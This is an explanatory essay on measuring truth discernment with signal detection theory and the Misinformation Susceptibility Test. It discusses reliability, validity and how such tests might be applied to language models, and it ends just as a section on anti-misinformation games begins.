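# Measuring truth discernment in language models with tools from misinformation psychology

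## Discernment, response bias and how signal detection theory separates them

Truth discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Psychologists who study misinformation have been measuring it in earnest since about 2016, mostly by showing volunteers real and fake news headlines and asking how accurate each one is. Some analyse the answers with signal detection theory, a statistical method from research on perception. The method separates discernment from response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer whether or not the claim is true. Some people believe most of what they read and others doubt most of it, but neither tendency makes them good at telling which claims are true.

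Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make judgements of this sort whenever a user asks whether a claim is true. Researchers could in principle give them the same tests and analyse the answers in the same way. Whether the results would be meaningful depends on what the tests measure in people and how far they measure the same thing in a model.

### What a discernment test asks

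Each item in a discernment test is one claim or headline, and the respondent judges whether it is true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) covers 67 papers that report such experiments. In some, participants answered yes or no, and in others they answered "how accurate is the claim in the above headline?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The average participant rated about 20 headlines.

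A test of discernment needs true headlines as well as false ones. If every headline is false, a respondent who answers "false" each time without reading a word gets a perfect score. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, mention an earlier study in which women did worse than men at judging headlines. All the headlines were false, so nobody can tell whether the women in the study were less discerning or just more willing to believe what they read. Evaluations of training courses can have the same problem, because a course that only makes people suspicious of everything will look like a success if belief in true news isn't measured too.

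So the test needs both true and false claims, and it yields two numbers. The hit rate (H) is the share of true claims that the respondent judges true. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of false claims that the respondent judges true.

| | Respondent answers "true" | Respondent answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | hit | miss |
| Claim is false | false alarm | correct rejection |

### Two distributions and a threshold

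Signal detection theory started with listeners trying to hear faint tones against noise, and psychologists have since applied it to memory, jury decisions and medical diagnosis. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This was partly because some doctors needed less evidence than others before calling an image abnormal. Doctors could differ in this way even if they saw equally well.

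In signal detection theory, each claim gives the respondent some amount of evidence that it is true, in the form of a sense of plausibility. True claims produce more evidence on average, but some true claims sound absurd and some false ones sound right, so the values for true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves. The respondent sets a threshold and answers "true" when the evidence exceeds it and "false" when it doesn't.

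Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example that applies directly to true and false claims. The false claims are centred at 0 and the true claims at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. In this case, 93.32% of the true claims lie above the threshold (the hit rate), as do 30.85% of the false claims (the false-alarm rate). Lowering the threshold increases both rates and raising it reduces both, so the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the two curves move further apart.

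The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the respondent's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime". It is the signal detection estimate of discernment. Nobody can observe the curves themselves, but the hit and false-alarm rates are enough to recover the distance. The calculation uses the function z, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Suppose the threshold sits at a point t. The share of false claims above it gives z(F) = −t. The true claims are centred d' further along, so z(H) = d' − t. Subtract one from the other and t drops out:

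d' = z(H) − z(F)

A d' of 0 means that the respondent cannot tell true from false at all. The position of the threshold comes from the same two rates. The neutral point is halfway between the two curves, where neither answer has an advantage, and the measure c is the distance from there to the threshold:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

With "true" as the signal, a positive c means reluctance to say "true" and a negative c means readiness to say it. (Some authors drop the minus sign or define the bias the other way round, so it pays to check before comparing two papers.)

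### Three respondents

Take a test with 100 true and 100 false claims, and three people who sit it.

| Respondent | H | F | Correct overall | Falsehoods accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .84 | .50 | 67% | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | .50 | .16 | 67% | 16 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | .84 | .16 | 84% | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |

A and B get the same number of answers right and have the same sensitivity, but A accepts three times as many falsehoods. This is entirely because A has a lower threshold for judging a claim true. The truth rate, the share of all claims judged true, is 67% for A and 33% for B.

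B and C would score the same on a test made up only of false claims, since each accepts 16 of them. But B also rejects half of the true claims, while C rejects only 16, and C has twice B's sensitivity. Telling A to be more sceptical could make it perform like B, rejecting 34 true claims it used to accept, but would not make it perform like C.

B is safer than A for some purposes, depending on the mix of true and false claims expected. In a stream of 1,000 claims of which 950 are true, A would make 177 mistakes, nearly all of them rejections of true claims, while B would make 483. A low threshold for accepting claims is sensible where most are true but risky where many are false, which is a good reason to report the threshold separately from discernment instead of combining them into one score. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, sensitivity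 and response bias each predicted how often participants judged false health claims true.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is free of response bias only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same spread. If the spreads differ, d' changes as the threshold moves, even though the curves overlap as much as before, so researchers use unequal-variance versions of the model. Researchers can't tell from yes-or-no answers whether these conditions hold.

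Perfect scores are also a problem. If a respondent rejects every false claim, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. The usual remedies adjust extreme rates slightly, for example by replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of false items. This keeps d' finite, but its maximum then depends on the length of the test. The maximum is about 5.2 with 100 items of each kind and about 3.9 with 20. For a respondent who makes almost no mistakes, the reported sensitivity therefore reflects the number of items more than the respondent's ability.

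### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

Graded answers give more information than yes-or-no answers. Suppose C rates each claim from 1 (surely false) to 4 (surely true), with the following results.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims | 2 | 14 | 34 | 50 |
| 100 false claims | 50 | 34 | 14 | 2 |

An analyst can split this four-point scale into "true" and "false" at three places. If only a 4 counts as "true", the hit rate is .50 and the false-alarm rate is .02. If 3 and 4 count, the rates are .84 and .16, the same as before. If everything except a 1 counts, they are .98 and .50. Each split applies a different threshold, from strict to lenient, to the same underlying evidence. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible thresholds. A four-point scale gives three points on the curve, and the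 analyst estimates the rest.

The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one. It runs from .5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation. Joining C's three points with straight lines gives an area of .90. Fitting a smooth curve, assuming normal distributions, gives .92, because the straight lines run below the curve. Where the conditions for d' hold, the AUC can also be calculated from yes-or-no answers by dividing d' by the square root of 2 and converting the result back into a proportion. This gives .76 for both A and B.

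The AUC is useful for comparing respondents who differ a lot in how readily they say "true", because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. But it doesn't show where a respondent would set the threshold when forced to answer, which is often what matters in practice. The ratings also allow a check on the equal-spread condition. If it holds, the points should fall on a line with a slope of 1 when plotted as z-scores.

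### The case for using the theory on fake news

Signal detection theory was more than 50 years old before researchers applied it to fake news. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argued that the field had been confusing ability with bias, and supported this by reanalysing other researchers' public data.

Their main example was a 2019 paper by Pennycook and Rand, which tested whether people believe fake news because they fail to think or because they reason in favour of their politics. Participants judged headlines that favoured Republicans or Democrats and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz that measures how well people override a wrong first hunch. High scorers were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, whichever party a headline favoured, and Pennycook and Rand concluded that lazy thinking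 matters more than partisan bias.

Batailler and colleagues recalculated the results as d' and c for each of roughly 3,400 participants. Reflective people had a higher d'. Politics clearly affected c, with participants having a lower threshold for headlines that suited their own side, a pattern other researchers call myside bias. Reflection and politics are compatible explanations, because the first concerns sensitivity and the second the threshold. If anything, the political effect was larger, accounting for about 4% of the variation in c, while reflection accounted for 2.6% of the variation in d'. Reflective people did not show less myside bias than others.

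A second reanalysis examined the finding that people are more inclined to believe a fake headline they have seen before. Familiarity lowered the threshold for believing both true and fake headlines. It may also have reduced discernment, but that effect was tiny and appeared in only one of the two experiments.

These results are more a demonstration than a settled account. Participants saw few headlines, so individual values of d' and c are rough. There was also too little data for ROC curves, so Batailler and colleagues had to collapse four-point ratings into two categories. With samples this large, even negligible effects can be statistically significant. Batailler and colleagues also grant that other models could separate ability from bias, and that their own rests on assumptions. They add that raw percentages rest on an assumption too, because they only make sense if people either detect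 a fake or don't, with nothing in between.

The basic case for separating discernment from response bias still seems strong. Batailler and colleagues give an example from criminal justice, where witnesses who see the members of a police lineup one at a time pick out fewer innocent people than witnesses who see everyone at once. Signal detection analyses traced the drop to witnesses becoming more cautious about picking anybody, although some researchers had taken it as a sign that the one-at-a-time format was more accurate. Other factors affect ability alone. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that hurrying people lowered their sensitivity to headlines from 1.44 to 1.17. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%, and those two percentages alone could not show whether sensitivity or response bias had changed.

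### How well people do

Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis provides the broadest human baseline, with 303 effect sizes from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, with a Cohen's d of 1.12, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in that direction. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. It is a different measure from d', and the two values aren't interchangeable.

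Pfänder and Altay measured response bias as skepticism bias, which is how far ratings of true news fall below the top of the scale minus how far ratings of false news rise above the bottom. If people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, the errors are 50 and 20 points, so the skepticism bias is 30. If they accept 80% and 50%, the difference in acceptance is still 30 points, but the skepticism bias is -30. The pooled skepticism bias was d = 0.32, a small bias towards doubt. Most studies report only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay had to measure discernment by subtracting the average rating of false news from that of true news. This method is common but flawed, because the difference can change when only the threshold has moved. For the studies with raw data, they also computed d' and c, and the main findings held.

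Sultan and colleagues applied the stricter method, signal detection theory, to 256,337 individual judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 studies. They estimated sensitivity at 1.19, with 67.87% of answers correct, about the score of respondents A and B above. But they found no overall bias. Their estimate of −0.03, where negative values mean a lean towards "false", was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

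Both meta-analyses found that people discern fairly well, but their results differ on whether people lean towards doubt. The rating scales may explain part of this difference. Someone who rates every true headline 3 out of 4 and every false one 1 has a skepticism bias by Pfänder and Altay's measure, but makes no errors once an analyst reduces the ratings to true and false, as Sultan and colleagues did. Consistent with this, Pfänder and Altay found a weaker bias in studies that used a yes-or-no question.

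The choice of headlines probably matters more. Nearly all these experiments take their false items from fact-checking sites, which pick out claims worth debunking, and their true items from mainstream outlets. Three papers in Pfänder and Altay's collection instead drew headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared and had people and fact-checkers rate them soon afterwards. In those papers, discernment was lower and participants leaned towards belief. The studies in the analysis by Sultan and colleagues also vary widely, with some leaning towards "true" and others towards "false". It therefore only makes sense to compare a language model's threshold with that of people who judged the same items under the same instructions, not with a single figure for all humans. Human sensitivity seems steadier, though it also varies with the items.

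### Reliability, stability and validity

To judge whether a score is useful, psychologists first look at its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. Respondent A's d' of 1, from 100 true and 100 false claims, has a standard error of about 0.2. With ten of each, roughly the length of a typical headline study, the standard error grows to about 0.6, and A could easily score 0.4 or 1.6. If the real sensitivities in a group of respondents have a standard deviation of 0.6, the long test has a reliability of .90 and the short one .50.

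Reliability also depends on who takes the test. In a group whose real sensitivities have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the reliability of the long version drops to .50 too, because the real differences are smaller while the measurement error stays the same. A test that ranks a broad sample of the public well might therefore be of little use for ranking a few language models of similar ability.

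Test-retest stability is how closely respondents' ranking on one occasion matches their ranking on a later one. Both measurement error and changes in the respondents affect it, so a test can be very consistent within one sitting and still have poor stability. People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, making the test look more stable than it is.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property the test is meant to measure, here discernment. Textbooks used to divide validity into separate types. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called that view fragmented and argued for a single concept supported by different kinds of evidence. Professional standards for testing now largely agree. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, explain those standards for practitioners and stress that the same test can be valid for one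 purpose and invalid for another.

Evidence on content concerns whether the items represent the domain. This can greatly affect results: in the headline studies, new sampling rules changed the apparent bias from doubt to credulity. Evidence on structure comes from the pattern of answers. If a test is supposed to measure one ability, the correlations among its items should be consistent with a single ability. Evidence also comes from relations with other measures. Sireci and Benítez describe 178 adult learners who took two different exams, each with a reading part and a maths part. Reading scores correlated at .73 across the exams and maths scores at .67, while reading and maths scores correlated with each other at only .45 to .50. Measures of the same skill agreed (convergent validity) and agreed less with measures of the other skill (discriminant validity). A discernment score should pass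 the same kind of check against, say, general knowledge.

Predicting behaviour is perhaps the hardest requirement, because people who judge accuracy when asked may not act on that judgement. Batailler and colleagues cite evidence that people will share a familiar falsehood even when they know it is false.

The standards also call for evidence about how respondents arrive at their answers. Sireci and Benítez describe a survey question about the importance of family that was asked in Spain and the Netherlands. The two sets of answers weren't comparable, because the Spanish word for family made respondents think of aunts and cousins, while the Dutch word made them think only of their household. Researchers could learn this from interviews but not from the scores. The risk that respondents interpret a question differently must be greater when one is a person and the other is a computer program.

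Researchers who test language models have begun to use these ideas, but unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct in the psychologists' sense and applies the convergent and discriminant checks to benchmark scores.

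### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that might follow. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and converse, and many recent models write out reasoning before they answer.

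The prompt is the text the model receives. In a discernment test, it would contain the claim, the question and any instructions. Small changes in wording can change the answer, and Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations among a benchmark's items, which human exams rarely need to do.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks a token. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of .70 and "false" .30. At a temperature of 1, the same claim will get the answer "true" about seven times in ten. At 0, the software always picks the likelier token. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to about .84 and .16, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about .60 and .40. A tester who runs each item once at a temperature of 1 adds random error that a setting of 0 would remove. If the developer makes the probabilities available, a tester can also use them as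 graded ratings to draw an ROC curve without asking the model how confident it is.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain no text. Unless the model can search the web, it has no record of later events and can judge claims about them only by how plausible they sound, much as a person does with an unfamiliar headline. Older claims carry a risk of contamination, which means that the training data include test items or answer keys. Most of the false headlines in human studies come from verdicts that fact-checkers publish online, so a model may have seen both the item and its answer during training. In that case, a high d' could reflect memory of the verdict and be poor evidence of how the model would handle a claim that no one has checked yet.

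## The Misinformation Susceptibility Test and what its scores mean

Most researchers who study fake news pick their own headlines for each experiment, so a difference between two studies may come from the people or from the headlines. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, tried to replace these improvised sets with one standard test. The main version, the MIST-20, has ten true and ten false headlines and takes under two minutes, and a shorter version, the MIST-8, has eight headlines. Respondents only say whether each headline is real or fake. The test has published statistics for every item and norms for the American and British public, which make it an obvious candidate for comparing a language model with people.

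### Writing and choosing the headlines

False headlines from fact-checking sites have the advantage of having circulated in real life, but participants may remember them. Maertens and colleagues wanted false headlines that nobody had seen, so they gave GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, sample items from five existing scales covering conspiracy beliefs, pseudo-profound nonsense and manipulative social media posts. GPT-2 produced thousands of similar headlines, and they removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. They took the true headlines from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as unbiased and highly factual, such as Reuters, the Associated Press, Gallup and Pew Research.

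Four misinformation researchers, from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, independently sorted the resulting 413 headlines into real and fake. A headline stayed in the pool if at least three of the four put it in its original category, which left 289. Three reviewers then cut the pool to 100 headlines, 44 false and 56 true.

The answer key is therefore based on where each headline came from, backed by expert opinion, and not on a fact-check of each claim. For example, the final test counts "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals" as false, though the headline names no officials, country or date and would be hard to disprove. People found it the hardest of the false headlines.

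The two kinds of headline differ in style as well as in truth. Five of the ten false headlines in the MIST-20 allege secret manipulation by the government or corporate interests, while seven of the ten true ones report opinion polls. Maertens and colleagues acknowledge that words like "manipulate", "vaccine" and "government" came in with the examples they gave GPT-2. A respondent who has learned to distrust one genre and trust the other could do well without knowing anything about the claims. (A language model may have further advantages, since a machine wrote the false headlines and the whole test is online.)

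### Factor analysis and item response theory

Maertens and colleagues narrowed 100 headlines to 20 by asking 409 American adults to sort them all as real or fake, then analysing the answers with two standard methods.

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many items. If people who get one headline right also tend to get certain others right, those headlines may all depend on the same factor. An item's loading measures how strongly it is tied to a factor. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation in a single item. Here the first two factors had eigenvalues of 10.89 and 7.82, and the third only 1.89. One of the two large factors corresponded to the true headlines and the other to the false ones. The researchers dropped 43 headlines with loadings below .40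 and two more whose variation the model accounted for poorly, which left 55.

Item response theory models the chance that a respondent of a given ability gets a given item right. The two-parameter version is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's ability, in standard deviations from the average. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. Take an item with b = 0 and a = 2. A respondent one standard deviation below average has a 12% chance of getting it right, and one who is one standard deviation above has an 88% chance. With a = 0.5 the chances would be 38% and 62%, and a right answer would tell you little about who gave it.

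Someone who knows nothing can still get half the answers right by guessing. Maertens and colleagues therefore used a three-parameter version with the guessing rate fixed at .50:

P(θ) = .50 + .50 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of a right answer at θ = b is now 75%. The test's developers looked for items with a discrimination of at least 2 (at least 3 for the MIST-8), difficulties between about −0.5 and 0.5, and varied topics. The final 20 items range in difficulty from −1.30, for a headline about officials who manipulate the weather, to 0.53, for the one about stock prices. In a separate check, no headline worked differently for men and women or for liberals and conservatives.

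The fixed guessing rate means that the model gives every respondent at least a 50% chance of getting any item right. But a respondent with a high threshold, who answers "fake" to nearly everything, will get far fewer than half of the true headlines right. The model has one ability parameter, θ, and no parameter for the threshold. This probably did little harm to the choice of items, but it is a reason not to read θ as pure discernment.

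### The five scores

Maertens and colleagues score the test with a scheme they call "Verification done", after the initials of its five parts. Veracity discernment (V) is the number of right answers out of 20. Real news detection (r) is the number of the ten true headlines judged real, and fake news detection (f) is the number of the ten false headlines judged fake. Distrust (d) and naïvité (n), which the researchers added after developing the test, are meant to capture response bias.

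The *Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* has ten true and ten false headlines, and its bias scores are simple counts. Distrust is the number of "fake" answers beyond ten, and naïvité is the number of "real" answers beyond ten, so at least one of them is always zero. The online version gives a score from −10 (overly skeptical) to +10 (overly gullible). One user who posted their result in a forum thread got nine true headlines and all ten false ones right, and scored −1 because they had answered "real" nine times, one fewer than the number of true headlines.

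In terms of hit rate and false-alarm rate, r is 10H, f is 10(1 − F), and distrust is 10(1 − H − F) whenever that is positive. The truth rate contains the same information. Distrust has the same sign as the threshold c, since both are zero when a respondent makes equally many errors of each kind. But because distrust measures how many more errors of one kind a respondent makes than of the other, while c is a distance along the scale of evidence, distrust shrinks as sensitivity grows, even if the threshold stays the same. The table gives the expected scores for respondents A and B from the earlier example and for a new respondent, D, with B's threshold and three times B's sensitivity.

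| Respondent | d' | c | r | f | V | Distrust | Naïvité |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| D | 3.0 | +0.5 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

D and B need the same amount of extra evidence before saying "real", but D's distrust score is less than half of B's. Anyone with a perfect test score necessarily has a distrust score of zero, whatever their threshold. Low distrust and naïvité scores therefore don't show that a high-scoring respondent has no response bias.

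The scores r and f are also not abilities in the sense of signal detection theory. A's higher r and lower f come entirely from its lower threshold.

People's thresholds for calling a headline true also affect how the factor analysis should be read. In the group of 409, the standard deviations were 3.35 for V, 2.43 for r and 2.10 for f, which implies a correlation of only about .09 between r and f. People who were good at recognising true headlines were hardly any better than others at recognising false ones. Either two separate skills or one skill combined with a threshold could produce this pattern. Ability raises both scores, while a high threshold raises f and lowers r. If people differ about equally in ability and threshold, the two effects on the correlation cancel. Maertens and colleagues expected some balancing of this kind, and chose a form of factor analysis that keeps the factors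 uncorrelated.

### Evidence from new samples

Maertens and colleagues then checked whether the structure held in people who had played no part in choosing the items. They gave the MIST-20 to 6,461 people in four samples, each recruited to match the American or British population on characteristics such as age and gender. They fitted a model with a factor for true headlines, a factor for false ones and a general discernment factor above both.

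| Sample (recruitment platform) | People | CFI | RMSEA | Reliability (ω) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (Respondi) | 3,479 | .90 | .041 | .76 |
| US (CloudResearch) | 510 | .92 | .035 | .75 |
| UK (Respondi) | 1,227 | .91 | .041 | .81 |
| UK (Prolific) | 1,245 | .86 | .038 | .70 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which the items are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and values above .90 are conventionally acceptable. RMSEA measures the remaining misfit, and values below .06 count as excellent. The fit is adequate by these standards, except in one sample where the CFI is too low. Maertens and colleagues mention that newer, simulation-based standards would require a CFI above .99.

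Support for the general factor is weaker than the overall fit suggests. Adding it improved the model clearly in the two British samples, only slightly in the large American one (p = .021 with 3,479 people) and not significantly in the small American one. A newer network-based method, which sorts items into clusters, found three clusters in the MIST-20 more often than two. Maertens and colleagues used that method to build a third version of the test, the MIST-16, which has four clusters and correlates at .81 with the MIST-20.

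Scores should also relate to other measures in sensible ways. The main correlations with the MIST-20 total were as follows.

| Other measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judging COVID-19 headlines true or false | .58 |
| Recognising manipulative social media posts (two samples) | .50 and .54 |
| Belief in COVID-19 myths | −.51 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (questionnaire) | .49 |
| Conspiracy mentality (questionnaire) | −.38 |
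| Cognitive Reflection Test | .29 |
| Judging items from the Go Viral! game | .26 |
| Finding meaningless profundities profound | −.21 |

Maertens and colleagues had predicted correlations of .50 to .80 with similar tests and weaker ones with conspiracy mentality and receptivity to nonsense. Most results matched these predictions, but the correlation with the Go Viral! items, which nobody had validated, was well below the predicted range. Conspiracy mentality, receptivity to nonsense and cognitive reflection together explained 19% of the variation in scores on the COVID-19 headline task, and adding the MIST-20 raised this to 37%.

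The evidence that the test measures an ability rather than an outlook is less convincing. The questionnaire on open-minded thinking predicts MIST scores about as well as a second misinformation test does, even though it contains no headlines. It measures agreement with statements about good thinking, such as that people should look for reasons they might be wrong. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* describes a 15-item questionnaire about people's own attitudes and behaviour that correlates at .52 to .64 with the MIST-20 and another discernment task. Trust in scientists correlates with the MIST-20 at .36. Many of the false headlines accuse the government of plots, so a high score may partly reflect a general disbelief in plots. Knowledge of current affairs seems to play a smaller part, since news consumption correlated with the score at only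 .22 in a separate American sample of 2,220.

Maertens and colleagues also published norms, in which the median American in the large sample got 14 of the 20 headlines right and the middle half scored between 11 and 17. The British median was 13. With a neutral threshold, 14 out of 20 corresponds to a d' of about 1.05, close to the 1.19 that Sultan and colleagues found across 31 studies. The headlines date from around 2019, and some are out of date, such as one about Hyatt's plans for hotel bathrooms by 2021. Maertens and colleagues accept that the test will need updating, as intelligence tests do. However, a sample of 547 Americans in August 2022 gave results much like those of 2020.

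### The retest after eight months

Eight months after the first session, 225 of the 409 original participants took the MIST-20 again. Their two scores correlated at .58, with a 95% confidence interval from about .49 to .66. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would on average score 0.58 standard deviations above it the second time, which matters to anyone using the scores to pick out good judges.

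Measurement error explains part of the change in scores between sessions. The test's reliability was .79 in the first session. If it was the same in the second, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores would be at most .79, even if nobody's ability had changed. Dividing the observed correlation of .58 by .79 gives about .73 as an estimate of the stability of whatever the test measures.

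Both figures are rough. The first session mixed the 20 headlines with 80 others and worded the question slightly differently, so Maertens and colleagues expect the true retest correlation to be higher. But nearly half the participants did not return, and those who did may have been unusually committed survey-takers. The correlation is for V alone, so a stable threshold could contribute to it.

### Other questions, answer formats and countries

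Some researchers ask whether a headline is accurate, others whether it is reliable or manipulative, and answer formats also vary. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, tested whether these differences affect MIST scores. They randomly assigned 2,622 Americans to eight groups, all of which judged the same 20 headlines. Five groups used a seven-point scale, each for a different question (how accurate, manipulative, reliable or trustworthy the headline was, or how real or fake). Two groups used a six-point scale, one for accuracy and one for real versus fake, and the last group chose between "real" and "fake".

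The main analysis checked for measurement invariance, meaning that a test works the same way in different groups. At the lowest level, the same pattern of factors fits every group. At the next, each item also has the same loading in every group. At the highest, people with the same standing on the factor also give the same average answer to each item, regardless of group. Only the highest level justifies comparing groups' average scores. The MIST-20 failed even the lowest level, both across questions and across answer formats. The MIST-8 reached the lowest level across questions and the middle level across formats. It reached the highest level only between the six-point and seven-point real-or-fake scales.

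Roozenbeek and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences as minor, because average scores were similar in most groups and related to other measures in similar ways. Across all groups combined, discernment correlated at .43 with open-minded thinking, −.34 with conservatism, .25 with numeracy and .15 with cognitive reflection. These similarities are reasonable grounds for pooling studies that compare how people rank on the test, but weak grounds for comparing scores across formats.

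The simple real-or-fake group scored .81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other seven groups scored between .68 and .72. Most of this gap probably comes from the scoring. A respondent who rates every true headline 6 out of 7 and every false one 2 out of 7 has separated them perfectly but scores only .83, because a full score requires ratings of 7 and 1. The same answers reduced to "real" and "fake" would score 1. A language model's ratings therefore can't be compared with norms from people who answered only "real" or "fake".

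Rating scales make the test more reliable. In their supplement, Roozenbeek and colleagues report a reliability (ω) of .73 for the simple format and .90 for the seven-point real-or-fake scale. Some of the gain may come from consistent habits unrelated to discernment, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. The supplement also compares each respondent's ordinary score with their AUC and finds correlations of .88 to .96 for ratings and 1.00 for yes-or-no answers. The correlation of 1.00 follows from the arithmetic. With yes-or-no answers the ROC curve has a single point, and the area under straight lines drawn through it is (1 + H − F)/2, which on a balanced test equals the share of right answers.

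*Profiling misinformation susceptibility*, a study by the University of British Columbia's PANGEA Lab with collaborators at Oxford, Cambridge and King's College London, has a much larger sample of 66,242 people in 24 countries. Members of Generation Z, people with less education, conservatives and people who did not identify as male scored lower, though ScienceAlert notes that the differences were not large. According to PsyPost's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large scale study finds*, the participants were visitors to a public website who took the 20-item version between June 2023 and July 2024 and agreed to share their answers. The large sample makes the averages precise, but people who seek out a misinformation test are not a cross-section of any country, and the test's name may put them on their guard. Maertens and colleagues had also advised against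 comparing scores between countries, even between the United States and Britain, where the test seemed to work similarly.

The developers posted a second version of their preprint, still titled *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, on 15 January 2026. The University of Oxford's record lists the same twelve authors and no changes to the items or scores.

### What 20 headlines can resolve

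Suppose a respondent judges eight of the ten true headlines real, and two of the ten false ones. H is .8 and F is .2, so d' is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The approximate standard error is

SE(d') = √[ H(1 − H) / (N φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N φ(z(F))²) ]

where N is the number of items of each kind and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. At z = ±0.84 the height is 0.28, so each term is .16 / (10 × .078), or about .204, and the standard error is √.408 = 0.64. The 95% confidence interval for d' runs from about 0.4 to 2.9, or from barely better than guessing to excellent. The threshold is hard to pin down too. The standard error of c is half that of d', and the interval around a neutral threshold reaches from −0.6 to +0.6, wide enough to include the thresholds of both A and B.

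A second respondent who gets one more headline of each kind right has a d' of 2.56. The seemingly large difference of 0.88 is smaller than its standard error of about 1.0. With 500 items of each kind and the same hit and false-alarm rates, the standard error of d' would be 0.09, and a difference of 0.3 between two respondents would be clear. Giving a language model the same 20 headlines many times would average out the randomness in its answers, but would not show how well it does on other headlines.

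The test cannot distinguish among people who get all 20 headlines right, because they all receive a d' of 3.4. This value comes from the usual log-linear correction for perfect scores, which adds half a "real" answer and one headline to the counts for each kind of headline. Ten "real" answers to ten real headlines become 10.5/11, or .955, and none to ten false headlines becomes 0.5/11, or .045. The next possible value, after a single mistake, is 2.8.

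Respondents with perfect scores may differ a lot in discernment. With a neutral threshold, someone whose real d' is 4 would get a perfect score 63% of the time, compared with 97% for someone whose real d' is 6. On 1,000 claims of similar difficulty, the first would make about 23 mistakes and the second one or two. A perfect score on 20 items is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. Few people get a perfect score on the whole test, but at least a fifth of the large American sample got all ten false headlines right.

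More headlines of the same kind would help less than one might expect, because Maertens and colleagues chose the items to separate average adults. Item response theory puts a number on this. An item's information is its contribution to the precision of the ability estimate, and the standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a guessing rate of .50, an item's information is

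I(θ) = a² p² (1 − p) / (1 + p)

where p is the probability from the two-parameter formula. As p approaches 1, the information falls to zero, since an item that a respondent is certain to get right reveals nothing about how far above it they are.

With the published values of a and b, the ten false headlines have a total information of 4.5 for a respondent of average ability, so the standard error is 0.47 standard deviations. For a respondent two standard deviations above average, the total information is 0.09 and the standard error is 3.3. This respondent gets all ten right about 99% of the time, as would anyone more able. It would take about 500 false headlines of the same kind to measure this respondent as precisely as the test measures an average one. A single item with a difficulty (b) of around 1.8 and a discrimination (a) of 3 would provide about nine times as much information about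 this respondent as the ten existing headlines combined.

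## The dispute over whether anti-misinformation games improve discernment

Researchers often test whether training works by comparing people's answers on headline tests before and after it. The best-known training consists of online games based on inoculation theory, which holds that seeing a weak version of a misleading argument helps people resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. Psychologists call this prebunking, as opposed to debunking, which corrects a false belief afterwards.

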